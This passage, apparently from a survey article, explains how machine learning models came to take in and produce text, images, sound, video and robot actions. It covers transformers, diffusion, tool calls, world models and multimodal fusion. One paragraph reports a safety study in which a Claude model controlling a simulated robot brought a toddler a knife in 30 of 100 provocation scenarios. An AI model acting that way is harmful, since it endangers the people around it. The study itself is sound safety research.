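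The formula doesn't depend on word order, so the network would give "tenant" the same vector in "The tenant sued the landlord" and "The landlord sued the tenant". Word counts have the same flaw. To fix it, Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each word that depends only on the word's position.

Transformers were much faster to train. A recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next, while a transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits graphics chips. The larger model trained in three and a half days on eight of these chips. It scored 41.8 in English-to-French translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The best previous system in the comparison combined several models and scored 41.29, but training it took about fifty times as many calculations. Nearly all large language models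 since then have been transformers.

### Treating a picture like a sentence

A transformer can process any sequence of vectors, whether or not they came from words. Images were difficult because treating every pixel as an item makes the sequence very long. Attention compares every item with every other, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels would require about 2.5 billion comparisons each time attention is computed.

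Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, avoided this by cutting the picture into patches. Patches of 16 × 16 pixels turn it into a sequence of 196 items, and the number of comparisons drops to 38,416. Their Vision Transformer processes a picture in four steps:

1. It writes out each patch as a row of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.
2. It multiplies each row by one trained matrix, which gives the patch a vector of the length the network uses.
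3. It adds a trained position vector to each patch, and puts one extra vector at the start of the sequence.
4. It passes the sequence through a standard transformer encoder, and a small classifier reads the label from the final value of the extra vector.

Cutting a picture into patches is almost the only part of this design that reflects the picture's two dimensions. At the start of training, the position vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours. By the end, patches that are close together or in the same row or column have similar position vectors.

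The transformer reduced the work of adding a modality. Researchers had also used convolution on spectrograms and text, but convolution assumes that the most useful information is nearby. With a transformer, once they have a way to cut the data into pieces and turn each piece into a vector, they can reuse the rest of the network, along with the software and hardware already tuned for it. Comparing every pair of pieces still takes a lot of computation for long recordings and videos, and someone still has to choose the size of the pieces.

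### Training without labels

AlexNet depended on people who had labelled over a million photographs. Self-supervised training gets its answers from the data itself, usually by hiding part of an example and training the network to predict it. Word embeddings already worked this way. Later language models either filled in hidden words, as Google's BERT did, or predicted the next word, as OpenAI's GPT models did. Ordinary text therefore supplies billions of examples that nobody has to label. People still needed labels to adapt the trained network to a particular task, but usually far fewer.

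Predicting hidden parts of the input was slower to help with images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a smaller Vision Transformer to predict hidden patches and then adapted it to ImageNet, where it reached 79.9% accuracy with one guess per photograph. This was 2 percentage points better than training on ImageNet from scratch, but 4 points worse than starting from a large labelled collection. One difficulty is that a network can often guess a missing patch from the patches around it without recognising any object. In 2021 Kaiming He and colleagues hid three quarters of each picture, which makes such guesses much harder. Their best model reached 87.8% using only ImageNet photographs.

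The need for labelled data fell most strikingly in speech recognition. In 2020 Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook trained a model, wav2vec 2.0, on the waveforms of 53,000 hours of recordings without transcripts. The model learned by picking the correct representation of each hidden stretch of sound from among several wrong ones. The researchers then adapted it with only ten minutes of transcribed speech. With help from a separate language model, it got 4.8% of words wrong on clear audiobook recordings and 8.2% on harder ones. These figures are not comparable with the 18.5% from 2011, because audiobooks are much easier than telephone calls. Whisper later trained instead on a vast number of transcripts from the internet, so labels remained useful where they already existed.

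### Was it data, computing power or design?

In the reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and they call the ImageNet dataset the essential missing ingredient. Their account is credible partly because it gives less credit to their own design, and convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s. But data can't be the whole explanation, because every team had access to the same kind of training set from 2010, and systems built on hand-designed features improved little with it. The number of layers also mattered. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers lowered the accuracy of AlexNet's first guess by about 2 percentage points, although each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the parameters.

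The experiments by Mikolov and colleagues separate data from model size more cleanly. They trained the same kind of word vectors on different amounts of text and with different numbers of values per word, then tested them on the word puzzles. These are the accuracies at the extremes:

| | 24 million words of text | 783 million words of text |
|---|---|---|
| 50 numbers per word | 13.4% | 23.2% |
| 600 numbers per word | 24.0% | 50.4% |

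More text alone added about 10 points and longer vectors alone added about 11, but the two together added 37. Either change also takes more computing power. At least for word vectors, it makes little sense to credit the gain to just one of them, because each helped much more when combined with the other.

In translation, a network's design made a clear difference by itself. Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same sentences by the same procedure, and attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. The network with attention scored higher even when it was trained on sentences of at most 30 words and the other on sentences of up to 50. It did not yet beat the best older method, a system built from tables of phrases, which scored 33.30 with the help of extra French text. The telephone experiment also suggests that design mattered, since both of its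 systems trained on the same 309 hours.

The Vision Transformer shows that the best design can depend on the amount of data. Trained on ImageNet alone, it was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues then trained both on random subsets of a private Google collection of 303 million labelled photographs. With 9 million, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that took about as much computation to run, but with 90 million or more it did better. The assumptions built into convolution help make up for a shortage of examples, so they become less useful as the data grows.

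Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained models on the full collection with varying amounts of computing power, and the Vision Transformer needed only a quarter to half as much as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Later work casts doubt on how general that advantage is. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an improved convolutional network on about 4 billion labelled images. It reached a best accuracy of 90.4% on ImageNet, matching the published results of Vision Transformers that had used similar amounts of computing power.

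The transformer was probably not necessary for recognising photographs well. Its larger contribution to the range of inputs was to let researchers working on text, images and sound use the same kind of network, so an improvement made for one was often useful for the others.

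## How did outputs grow from labels to text, images and actions?

AlexNet took in 150,528 numbers for each photograph and chose among 1,000 labels. Systems now produce paragraphs, pictures, speech and commands that move a robot's arm. These outputs were hard to produce because their parts depend on one another and can combine in an enormous number of ways. Autoregressive and diffusion models removed most of this difficulty. Autoregressive models build an output one piece at a time, while diffusion models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture or a movement.

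### Labels that depend on each other

A classifier can label a whole sentence as a question or a complaint. Labelling each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech is harder, because the right label for one word depends on its neighbours. In "They can fish", "can" is usually an auxiliary verb and "fish" is the main verb, but if the people work in a cannery, "can" is the main verb and "fish" is a noun. A program that labels each word separately might label "can" as an auxiliary and "fish" as a noun, which fits neither reading.

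Researchers call tasks like this structured prediction. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) describes it as an extension of classification to objects such as sequences and trees, in which a confident prediction about one part can influence less confident predictions nearby. One way to do this is to score the whole sequence, with extra points for labels that go well together. With invented scores, the four options for "can" and "fish" come out like this:

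| Labels | "can" | "fish" | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary, main verb | 5 | 5 | +3 | 13 |
| Auxiliary, noun | 5 | 6 | −3 | 8 |
| Main verb, noun | 4 | 6 | +2 | 12 |
| Main verb, main verb | 4 | 5 | −2 | 7 |

Word by word, the best labels are "auxiliary" and "noun", but that combination comes third once the pair scores count.

A program can easily try four combinations, but with 45 possible labels for each word, a common number for English, a 20-word sentence has 45²⁰ combinations, or about 10³³. *Quantum Algorithms for Structured Prediction* (2018) distinguishes structured prediction from ordinary classification by this exponential growth.

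The Viterbi algorithm is a shortcut that works if the score involves only neighbouring labels. The program moves along the sentence and, for each label the current word could have, keeps only the best-scoring sequence of labels that ends in it. It can drop the others because the scores still to come don't depend on the labels of earlier words. This takes 19 × 45 × 45 = 38,475 comparisons for the whole sentence. Training still took a lot of computation, as *Learning as Search Optimization* (2009) points out, because the program had to repeat the search many times while it learned. The shortcut also prevents the score from directly linking the labels of distant words. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys", four places back.

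Finding the best outline of an object is harder. An outline amounts to a label for every pixel, "inside" or "outside", so a 224 × 224 picture has 2 to the power of 50,176 possible outlines, a number with 15,105 digits. Pixels have neighbours above and below as well as to the sides, so the program would have to keep a best score for each of the roughly 10⁶⁷ possible labellings of a row. Fast exact methods exist for some special cases, such as when there are two labels and the score only rewards neighbours for having the same label. According to *Exact inference in structured prediction* (2019), very few such cases are known, although approximate methods often work very well in practice.

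*Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) explains that the parameters that are best for a perfect search may not be best for an approximate one, which examines only some of the options. It therefore made the search part of what the system learns. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) describes the key step as splitting the output into a sequence of smaller predictions that depend on one another, much as language models now do when they generate text.

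Better networks made most of the searching unnecessary for outlines. In 2015 Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues published U-Net, a convolutional network for outlining cells in microscope images. It labels all the pixels at once, and because each label depends on a large area of the picture, neighbouring labels mostly agree without a search. But this only works when there is one right answer. If someone asks for a picture of a dog, the dog could face left or right, and a network that predicts the average value of each pixel will produce a blur of both.

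### One token at a time

An autoregressive model produces its output in order, and each new token depends on the input x and on all the tokens so far. The probability of a complete output y with n tokens is a product:

p(y | x) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

This is the ordinary rule for the probability of several events in a row, so it is exact. Unlike the pair scores, it lets a verb depend on a noun any number of words earlier. Whisper's decoder computes one factor of this product at each step.

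Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog running after a cat, and the output is a caption of three tokens. These probabilities are invented:

| Caption | First token | Second token | Third token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs chase cats | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Cats flee dogs | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.243 |

The 0.4 is the probability of "chase" given the photograph and the word "Dogs". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible captions of this length, but the network calculates only 100,000 probabilities at each of three steps.

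The example also shows that the old search problem remains. "Dogs" is the most probable first word, so a program that always takes the most probable next word ends up with a caption half as probable as "Cats flee dogs". Finding the single best output is still hard in general, and translation systems often keep several partial sentences as candidates to improve their chances of finding it. But most uses need only a good output. The program can draw each token at random according to its probability, and "Cats flee dogs" will then come up about a quarter of the time, which matches its probability under the model.

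Training is faster than generation because the correct caption is already available, so a transformer can learn to predict all three tokens at once. During generation, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and an early mistake stays in the sequence and affects every later token.

The method also works for sound and pictures if there are not too many steps. In 2016 Aäron van den Oord and colleagues at DeepMind used a network called WaveNet to generate speech one sample at a time, taking 16,000 steps for each second of sound. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels would take 150,528 steps at one number per step. OpenAI's first DALL·E, from January 2021, shortened the sequence by representing a picture as 1,024 tokens, each covering a small square.

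### Pictures from noise

The earlier method for generating realistic pictures was the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a picture, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator is wrong more often. Nobody has to define what makes a picture realistic, and a trained generator makes a picture in a single pass. But training was unstable, because each network's task kept changing as the other improved. Generators also tended to produce only a few kinds of picture, since a narrow range of convincing results was enough to fool the discriminator.

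Diffusion replaced this contest with a more predictable exercise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed it in 2015, and Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel got it to produce high-quality pictures in 2020. During training, a program mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε, and the network has to estimate the noise:

x = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

The number a sets the mixture, from almost pure noise near 0 to almost the original picture near 1. Suppose a is 0.25 and one pixel has a brightness of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the noise value is −1, the mixed pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 = −0.466. A network that correctly estimates the noise as −1 lets us recover the original brightness, since (−0.466 + 0.866) / 0.5 = 0.8. The network can't estimate the noise from one pixel alone, so it has to use the rest of the picture, and it learns how the pixels of real photographs fit together.

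To generate a new picture:

1. The program fills a grid with random noise.
2. The network estimates how much of each value is noise.
3. The program removes a little of the estimated noise. In the 2020 version it also adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. It repeats the last two steps, 1,000 times in the 2020 version, until a clean picture remains.

Removing all the noise in one big step would produce a blur, because pure noise is compatible with every possible picture and the network's best first estimate is something like their average. With small steps, the broad shapes settle early and the details follow from them. Each step revises every pixel, so a dog's head and tail can develop together. Ho and colleagues used a version of U-Net, a network originally designed to outline cells.

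If the network also receives each picture's caption during training, a new caption can guide what it generates. Stable Diffusion, which became public in August 2022, reduced the computation by removing noise from a compressed representation of 16,384 numbers. A decoder then turns this into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, which consists of 786,432 numbers. Later methods also cut the number of denoising steps to a few dozen or fewer. Some recent image generators are autoregressive instead, and researchers have built diffusion models for text.

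### Outputs that act

Learning systems have produced actions as outputs since Samuel's checkers program, which returned moves. In 1988, ALVINN returned steering directions. Both systems chose from actions specific to one task. A language model can be more general because text can express a request to almost any software.

In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format. If a user asks for the temperature in Oslo, the model might produce:

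```
{"tool": "weather", "city": "Oslo"}
```

A separate program recognises the format, gets the current temperature from a weather service and adds it to the model's input. The model then continues generating from there. OpenAI began offering this to developers in June 2023 as "function calling".

Much software has no such format for requests, but nearly all of it has a screen. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer through screenshots. The model takes in a picture of the screen and writes an action, such as text to type or the coordinates of a click. A program carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. The position of a click on a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel screen contains at most about 21 bits, far less than a sentence, but the model has to find the right spot and then respond to what happens next. *VIA* (2026) used a similar arrangement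 for robots, which off-the-shelf agents steered through a visual interface without extra training.

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) took models that answered questions about pictures and trained them to write commands for a robot arm as text. Each command has eight whole numbers. The first sets whether to stop, the next three set how far to move the hand, another three set how to turn it, and the last sets the gripper. The last seven each have 256 possible values, so a command contains at most 57 bits. If the hand's range in one direction were 20 centimetres, the smallest movement would be about 0.8 millimetres.

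The models needed no new parts to output robot commands, because Brohan and colleagues represented the commands with existing tokens. One model already had a token for each whole number up to 1,000, and in another they reassigned the 256 rarest tokens. During robot tasks, the software blocked every token that was not a valid command. They trained the models on a mix of web data and demonstrations recorded with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. The resulting model could pick out a rock to use as a hammer, although its physical skills stayed within the range of the demonstrations. The largest version produced only one to three commands a second.

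Later robot models reduced this delay by producing several movements at once. *S²-VLA* (2026) divides current designs into those that write action tokens in sequence and those with a separate component for actions, which often uses diffusion or flow matching. Flow matching is similar to diffusion, and trains the network to predict how to move from noise towards real data. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's recent movements instead of noise, to reduce the repeated passes through the network that slow the robot down.

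*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that combines both methods. The main network, with 4 billion parameters, learns to predict action tokens. The tokens use a scheme called FAST, which compresses a series of movements by describing it in terms of frequencies (*MachEmbodied-U0*, 2026). A smaller network, with 860 million parameters, uses the main network's internal representation to generate the actual movements by flow matching. The model can also take in a generated picture of how the scene should soon look, which specifies details that an instruction like "open the fridge door" leaves out. Other developers have increased the number of joints a model controls. In July 2026 Google DeepMind extended its robot models to the whole body, as announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

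By September 2026, robot control no longer required a specialised model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored slightly higher on average than the best public robot model in the tests of *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), though it did worse on tasks that needed precision. Astra writes positions and gripper openings as ordinary numbers inside a tool call, with no added component for actions (Du, Kuang and colleagues, *AgentRoboCritic*, 2026). In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), Astra first wrote its own control program, which sent targets to the arms 30 times a second. Astra then planned one to three seconds of movement at a time and checked the cameras before planning more.

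Astra's skill probably does not come mainly from having learned robot movements. When *Embo-Harness* (2026) had it set every joint angle directly, it succeeded only 20% of the time, far less often than when it chose where the hand should go and conventional software worked out the joint angles. Writing actions as text also uses many tokens. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) counted 1.132 billion over 50 attempts at robot tasks, or about 23 million per attempt. Sharing the work with a learned robot model cut this by nearly half. *Cléo* (Feng, 2026) avoids the delay of reasoning during a task by having an agent build a simulated environment, generate data in it and train a fast controller beforehand. The robot then runs only the controller.

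Unlike a written answer, an action takes effect before anyone can review it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on the same everyday situations as written scenarios and as simulated robot tasks. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but Claude Haiku 5.5, when controlling a robot, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The situations were meant to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it shows that a model that answers well in writing may still act unsafely.

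### Worlds that respond to their users

A video model can generate all the frames of a clip together, because nothing in the clip depends on the viewer. An interactive world has to be generated autoregressively over time, since the next frame may depend on a key the user hasn't pressed yet. It also has to respond in real time. Genie 3, Google DeepMind's 2025 world model, ran at 24 frames a second in 720p, according to the NeurIPS talk listing *Genie 3*. That comes to about 66 million numbers a second.

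Consistency depends on how much of the past the model can use. Oasis, a Minecraft imitation from late 2024, generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024) found that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground led to a completely new world, presumably because the frame no longer showed any of the old one. Genie 3 used up to a minute of earlier material, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

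Genie 4 followed in October 2026. It was Google's first real-time world model to generate sound, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). A user creates a world from a description or a picture, then explores it and types requests for changes, such as new weather or an extra character, while it runs. Characters can talk with the user, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page. In one robotics experiment, a Gemini model wrote a step-by-step plan and passed it to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation ran.

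The page also lists the model's weaknesses. Continuous interaction lasts only about a minute, although Google described Genie 3's worlds as consistent for several minutes. Objects and details can drift, especially after several complicated changes, and legible writing often appears only if the original description includes it. Select testers had access first, and developers gained it on 19 November, when Google added the model to the Gemini API.

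### Did outputs lag behind inputs?

Systems passed well-known recognition tests for images, speech and video before they could generate convincing examples of them. The length of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. Recognition is naturally judged against a person's error rate, and generation by whether people can tell the result from the real thing or rate it about as highly.

By December 2015, ResNet made fewer errors than a trained person when labeling ImageNet images. Generated images first became convincing for faces. Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia published StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, in December 2019. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported that people who tried to tell its faces from real ones were right only 48.2% of the time.

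Speech had the shortest gap. In October 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported a system that got 5.8% of words wrong when transcribing telephone conversations, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. In December 2017 Jonathan Shen and colleagues at Google published Tacotron 2, which generates speech from text. Listeners rated its speech 4.53 out of 5, and recordings of a person 4.58.

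Progress in video is harder to date. In May 2017 a model by João Carreira and Andrew Zisserman at DeepMind correctly identified the action in 98% of clips, choosing from 101 kinds, but the test was narrow and had no firm human score to compare against. OpenAI's Sora, from February 2024, produced clips of up to a minute that often looked real, though OpenAI admitted that it got basic physics wrong, such as how glass shatters.

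| | Recognition | Generation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | October 2016 | December 2017 | 14 months |
| Images | December 2015 | December 2019 (faces only) | 4 years |
| Video | May 2017 | February 2024 | almost 7 years |

These gaps partly reflect how easy the recognition tests were, since choosing among 1,000 labels is a much narrower task than drawing whatever a user describes. The gap for images nearly vanishes if recognition and generation both have to be open-ended. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which drew pictures from free-form descriptions, and DeepMind presented Flamingo, which answered free-form questions about pictures. Both models still made many mistakes.

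The order is also specific to machine learning. By the 1980s, engineers had built intelligible speech synthesisers from hand-written rules, including the one that voiced NETtalk's output. Films used realistic computer graphics long before any program could reliably recognise what the images showed.

In robotics, output still seems weaker than input. Du and colleagues found that only 0.2% of Astra's failed actions involved a different object, category or order from the one it had just stated. Most failures were physical, and poor grasping was the main cause. Astra classified the failures itself, but its judgments agreed closely with people's on a sample of 400 actions.

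## How does one model take in and produce several types of data?

The same transformer can process a photograph, a recording and a sentence once a program has converted each into vectors of the same length. Designs differ mainly in how much of the network different types of data share. They also differ in whether the model produces pictures by choosing pieces from a list, as it does with words, or by removing noise.

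### Turning pictures and sound into tokens

The Vision Transformer cuts a 224 × 224 picture into 196 patches and turns each into a continuous token, a vector whose numbers can take any value. Text tokens are discrete because they come from a fixed list. A language model writes by choosing tokens from that list, so it cannot produce continuous vectors in the same way.

To make a picture discrete as well, developers train a codebook, which is a numbered list of typical vectors. An encoder converts each small square of the picture into a vector, and the program replaces that vector with the number of the closest entry. Real codebooks have thousands of entries, but suppose one has only four: 1 is (0, 0), 2 is (0, 9), 3 is (9, 0) and 4 is (9, 9). A square with the vector (1, 7) becomes token 2. A decoder can later turn token 2 back into pixels, but it loses some detail because it has to start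 from (0, 9) instead of (1, 7).

Sound can be turned into tokens in much the same way. At 40 tokens a second, each token covers 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples of speech recorded at 16 kHz. One code describes that much sound only roughly, so many systems use several codes for the same moment. Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, divides sound into 12.5 frames a second and gives each frame eight codes, according to An and colleagues. One of the eight mostly captures the words, and errors in it count 100 times as much during training as errors in the others.

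The other codes add detail by correcting the error that remains. With single numbers, for example, a first codebook of 0, 5 and 10 would turn 7.2 into 5, and a second codebook of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 would add 2 to give 7. The two codebooks have eight entries in total, while a single codebook would need 15 to be as precise.

### What one minute of speech costs

Suppose a person talks to a camera for a minute, at 150 words a minute and about 1.33 tokens a word. This table assumes 40 tokens for each second of sound and one video frame a second:

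| Form | Calculation | Tokens | Comparisons in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 150 × 1.33 | about 200 | 40,000 |
| Sound | 60 × 40 | 2,400 | 5.8 million |
| Video without sound | 60 × 196 | 11,760 | 138 million |

The last column is the square of the number of tokens, because attention compares every token with every other. The video has about 59 times as many tokens as the transcript but needs about 3,460 times as many comparisons. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

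The token rates are round numbers, and real systems vary widely. Moshi's scheme produces 6,000 sound codes a minute. Meta's Chameleon model uses 1,024 tokens for every picture, so the same minute of video at one frame a second would take 61,440 tokens. That frame rate is too slow to follow the speaker's lips. At 24 frames a second and 196 tokens a frame, the minute would take 282,240 tokens.

The extra tokens preserve the speaker's tone, pauses and expression, but many of them repeatedly encode the same wall behind the speaker. Developers therefore try to use fewer tokens for less important parts. InternVL-3.5 uses 256 tokens for detailed regions and 64 for plain background, which An and colleagues say halves the total. Kimi K2.5 averages neighbouring frames. Gemma 4 31B lets the user set the number of tokens, so they can use more for reading a document than for recognising a simple object.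 Compression may remove details that the model needs to answer a question.

A video model also needs the position and time of each patch. Qwen3-VL gives every token three coordinates, for time, height and width. GLM-5V-Turbo inserts tokens that give the time between the frames, which helps with tasks such as finding the goals in a football match.

### Three kinds of fusion

An and colleagues classify model designs by how deeply they integrate different types of data. In the formulas, m₁ to mₙ are the inputs, such as a photograph and a question, and E₁ to Eₙ are their encoders.

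Late fusion connects parts that already work separately:

output = G(LLM(P₁(E₁(m₁)), …, Pₙ(Eₙ(mₙ))))

The system encodes each input, converts the encodings into vectors of the size that a large language model (LLM) accepts, and runs the LLM on them. If the answer must be a picture or sound, a separate generator G makes it from the LLM's output.

LLaVA, which Haotian Liu and colleagues published in 2023, is a simple example without a generator. Suppose a user supplies a photograph and asks what the dog in it is chasing. CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions, turns the photograph into 256 vectors. A small component called a projector multiplies each vector by a trained matrix so that the result has the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model takes in these vectors together with those of the question and writes "a cat".

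Training LLaVA took little compute because most of the model was already trained. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, then trained the projector and the language model together, and kept the image encoder fixed throughout. The fixed encoder is also the design's main weakness, because if it discards the name on the dog's collar, training the language model for longer cannot recover it.

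Mid-fusion connects the parts more deeply:

output = Backbone(C(E₁(m₁), …, Eₙ(mₙ)))

Each type of data still has its own encoder, but connection C feeds the encoders' outputs into the inner layers of a shared backbone network. Developers usually train at least some of the encoders along with the backbone.

In CogVLM, also from 2023, the photograph of the dog again goes through an encoder. Every layer of the backbone has one set of matrices for picture vectors and another for word vectors. Attention compares all the vectors together, so the vector for "chasing" can draw on the patches that show the cat. CogVLM leaves the encoder unchanged until the last stage of training and then adjusts it at a tenth of the usual rate, since a rate that suits a language model is typically too high for an encoder. Qwen2-VL instead trains the encoder first, then trains the encoder and language model together,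 and leaves the encoder unchanged while tuning the model for conversation.

Early fusion puts everything into one sequence from the start:

output = Transformer(T(m₁) ∪ … ∪ T(mₙ))

The system converts every type of data into tokens and combines them. A single transformer trains on all of them from the first step.

Meta's Chameleon (2024) turns the photograph into 1,024 tokens. Each comes from a codebook of 8,192 picture tokens, which the model treats as extra entries in its vocabulary. It answers the question about the dog in text tokens. If the user then asks for a picture of the dog asleep, the same network produces a marker that opens a picture, followed by 1,024 picture tokens, which a decoder converts into pixels.

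The boundaries between these designs are less clear than the formulas suggest. An and colleagues list Nemotron3-Nano-Omni as a native model, although it follows the late-fusion formula by passing sound through an encoder and a small projector into its language model. They define early fusion as working without separate, frozen encoders, but they also explain that developers train the codebooks beforehand and then freeze them, because changing a codebook would change the meaning of every token.

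The three designs are better understood as alternatives than as stages. An and colleagues call early fusion the "optimal pinnacle" of this progression, but they also report that most leading models for understanding images still use a separate vision encoder.

### Discrete tokens or continuous pictures

Chameleon's approach is attractive because words and pictures need only one training objective, predicting the next token. The model can place a picture anywhere in a text, and developers can reuse most of the software they built for language models.

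Converting an image into tokens loses detail. Each of Chameleon's image tokens represents 16 × 16 pixels on average. The raw colours of those pixels take 16 × 16 × 3 × 8 = 6,144 bits, while one choice among 8,192 codes contains at most 13. Most of a photograph survives because neighbouring pixels are similar, but small writing is often lost. Generation is also slow, since the model has to choose 1,024 tokens per image, one after another.

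Chameleon was difficult to train too, because words and picture tokens compete in the same softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The scores can therefore drift upwards together until the computer can no longer handle them accurately. To prevent this, Chameleon's developers added a penalty to the training error:

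penalty = 10⁻⁵ × (log Z)²

Z is the sum that softmax divides by. The penalty is about 0.00006 for scores of 2, 1 and 0, and about 0.1 for scores of 102, 101 and 100. The developers also rescaled the queries and keys before attention compared them. An and colleagues report that without the rescaling, training broke down about a fifth of the way through.

Transfusion, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues published in August 2024, keeps pictures continuous. A separate encoder compresses a picture into patches, and one transformer processes the patches and the words. The transformer learns to predict the next token of text and, as in a diffusion model, to estimate the noise in a picture. Training combines the two errors:

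L = L_text + 5 × L_image

The factor of 5 came from preliminary tests. Attention also differs between the two types. For each word, the model can use only what comes before it, because it writes text in order, whereas for each patch of a picture it can use all the other patches. When the model produces the marker that opens a picture, the program adds patches of noise. The model turns these into a picture by diffusion, then continues with text.

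Transfusion avoids rounding pictures to the nearest code and refines every patch at once, but its developers must balance two errors and maintain two ways of generating output. Zhou and colleagues, Transfusion's own inventors, compared the two designs directly and found that Transfusion made better pictures from text with less than a third of the computation. It also needed less computation to predict text equally well, even though both designs handle text the same way. Competition between words and picture tokens may explain this.

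Discrete models have improved since then. Emu3.5 has a codebook of 131,072 entries, 16 times as many as Chameleon's. It can also predict many picture tokens in parallel, which makes generation about 20 times as fast. An and colleagues mark only nine of the 43 models in their table as fully discrete, and they say that the best models for understanding images mostly use continuous vectors, although they also write that leading research has "decisively shifted" to discrete tokens.

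Continuous designs have a further problem when one model both reads and draws pictures. A model can recognise a dog without tracking the exact position of each hair, but it needs that kind of detail to draw the dog. Janus-Pro uses separate encoders for the two tasks, while TUNA-2 gives the transformer raw patches with no pretrained encoder.

### Converting pictures without describing them

Some systems convert other types of data to and from text, rather than directly between each other, which reduces the number of conversions needed. With 15 types, including text, a model needs 14 conversions into text and 14 out of it, compared with 15 × 14 = 210 to convert each type directly into every other.

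Text is bad at recording exact positions, though. A depth map gives the distance from the camera to each point in a scene. A map with 224 × 224 points and 256 possible distances can hold up to 401,408 bits, while a 100-token description holds about 1,660. The description might mention a chair in front of a window, but a picture made from it would probably put the chair in a slightly different place.

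*MODUS* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2026) trained a model, also named MODUS, to convert directly between 15 types of data. To turn a depth map into a photograph, the model takes in the map both as features that summarise its content and as a compressed version that keeps the spatial detail. An instruction specifies the type of output. The model then starts from noise and uses flow matching to produce the photograph, and can attend to the depth map throughout. When the output is a sequence, the model predicts discrete tokens instead. For example, it describes a box around an object with four numbers from 0 to 999, which give the positions of two opposite corners.

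The researchers started from BAGEL, a model for text and images, and assembled 29 million training examples, each describing one picture in several types of data. Each training step used one type as the target and one to three others as inputs. At first the model often produced the wrong type, such as a map of surface directions when it was instructed to produce depth. The model generates its output by removing noise in steps, and the earliest steps mostly determine which type appears. The usual training method samples those steps less often, so the researchers sampled all steps equally, which reduced the problem.

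MODUS can also work in stages. For example, it can generate a depth map, then use that map and the original input to generate another output. Ye and colleagues report that MODUS is competitive with models built for single tasks.

The figure of 15 types is generous, however, because most of them, apart from text and photographs, are maps, boxes and features computed from photographs. The types the paper describes do not include sound or video. As the paper says, MODUS has no components or training objectives specific to one type of data, but it does use separate parameters and objectives for sequences and for picture-like data.

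### What current models accept and produce

The table of inputs and outputs in An and colleagues covers 43 models. All of them accept text, and 34 produce it. Six rows look wrong when compared with the models' names or with descriptions elsewhere in the same survey:

- Qwen-Audio has ticks for images and video but none for sound.
- OmniVoice, a speech generator, has a tick for image input.
- HunyuanVideo-1.5 has no tick for image input, although its training included making videos from images.
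- Mamoda2.5 has no ticks for video, although the survey says it learns to generate and edit video.
- LLaDA2.0-Uni and OneCAT have ticks for sound, but the survey describes them as models of text and images.

Here are the totals before and after changing those rows:

| | Accept, as printed | Accept, corrected | Produce, as printed | Produce, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 39 | 38 | 17 | 17 |
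| Sound | 14 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Video | 25 | 25 | 10 | 11 |

The corrections are probably right, and they barely change the pattern. More than twice as many models accept images or video as produce them, while the difference for sound is smaller. Eight models accept all four types and none produces all four, with or without the corrections.

These counts cover only a selection of models. An and colleagues included only open models and models whose developers had published enough about the design, so the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing. Some families, such as Llama 4 and Wan 2.2, appear twice. The table is supposed to contain only native models, yet the survey's text gives two of the table's models, Video-LLaVA and Qwen3-Omni, as examples of late fusion.

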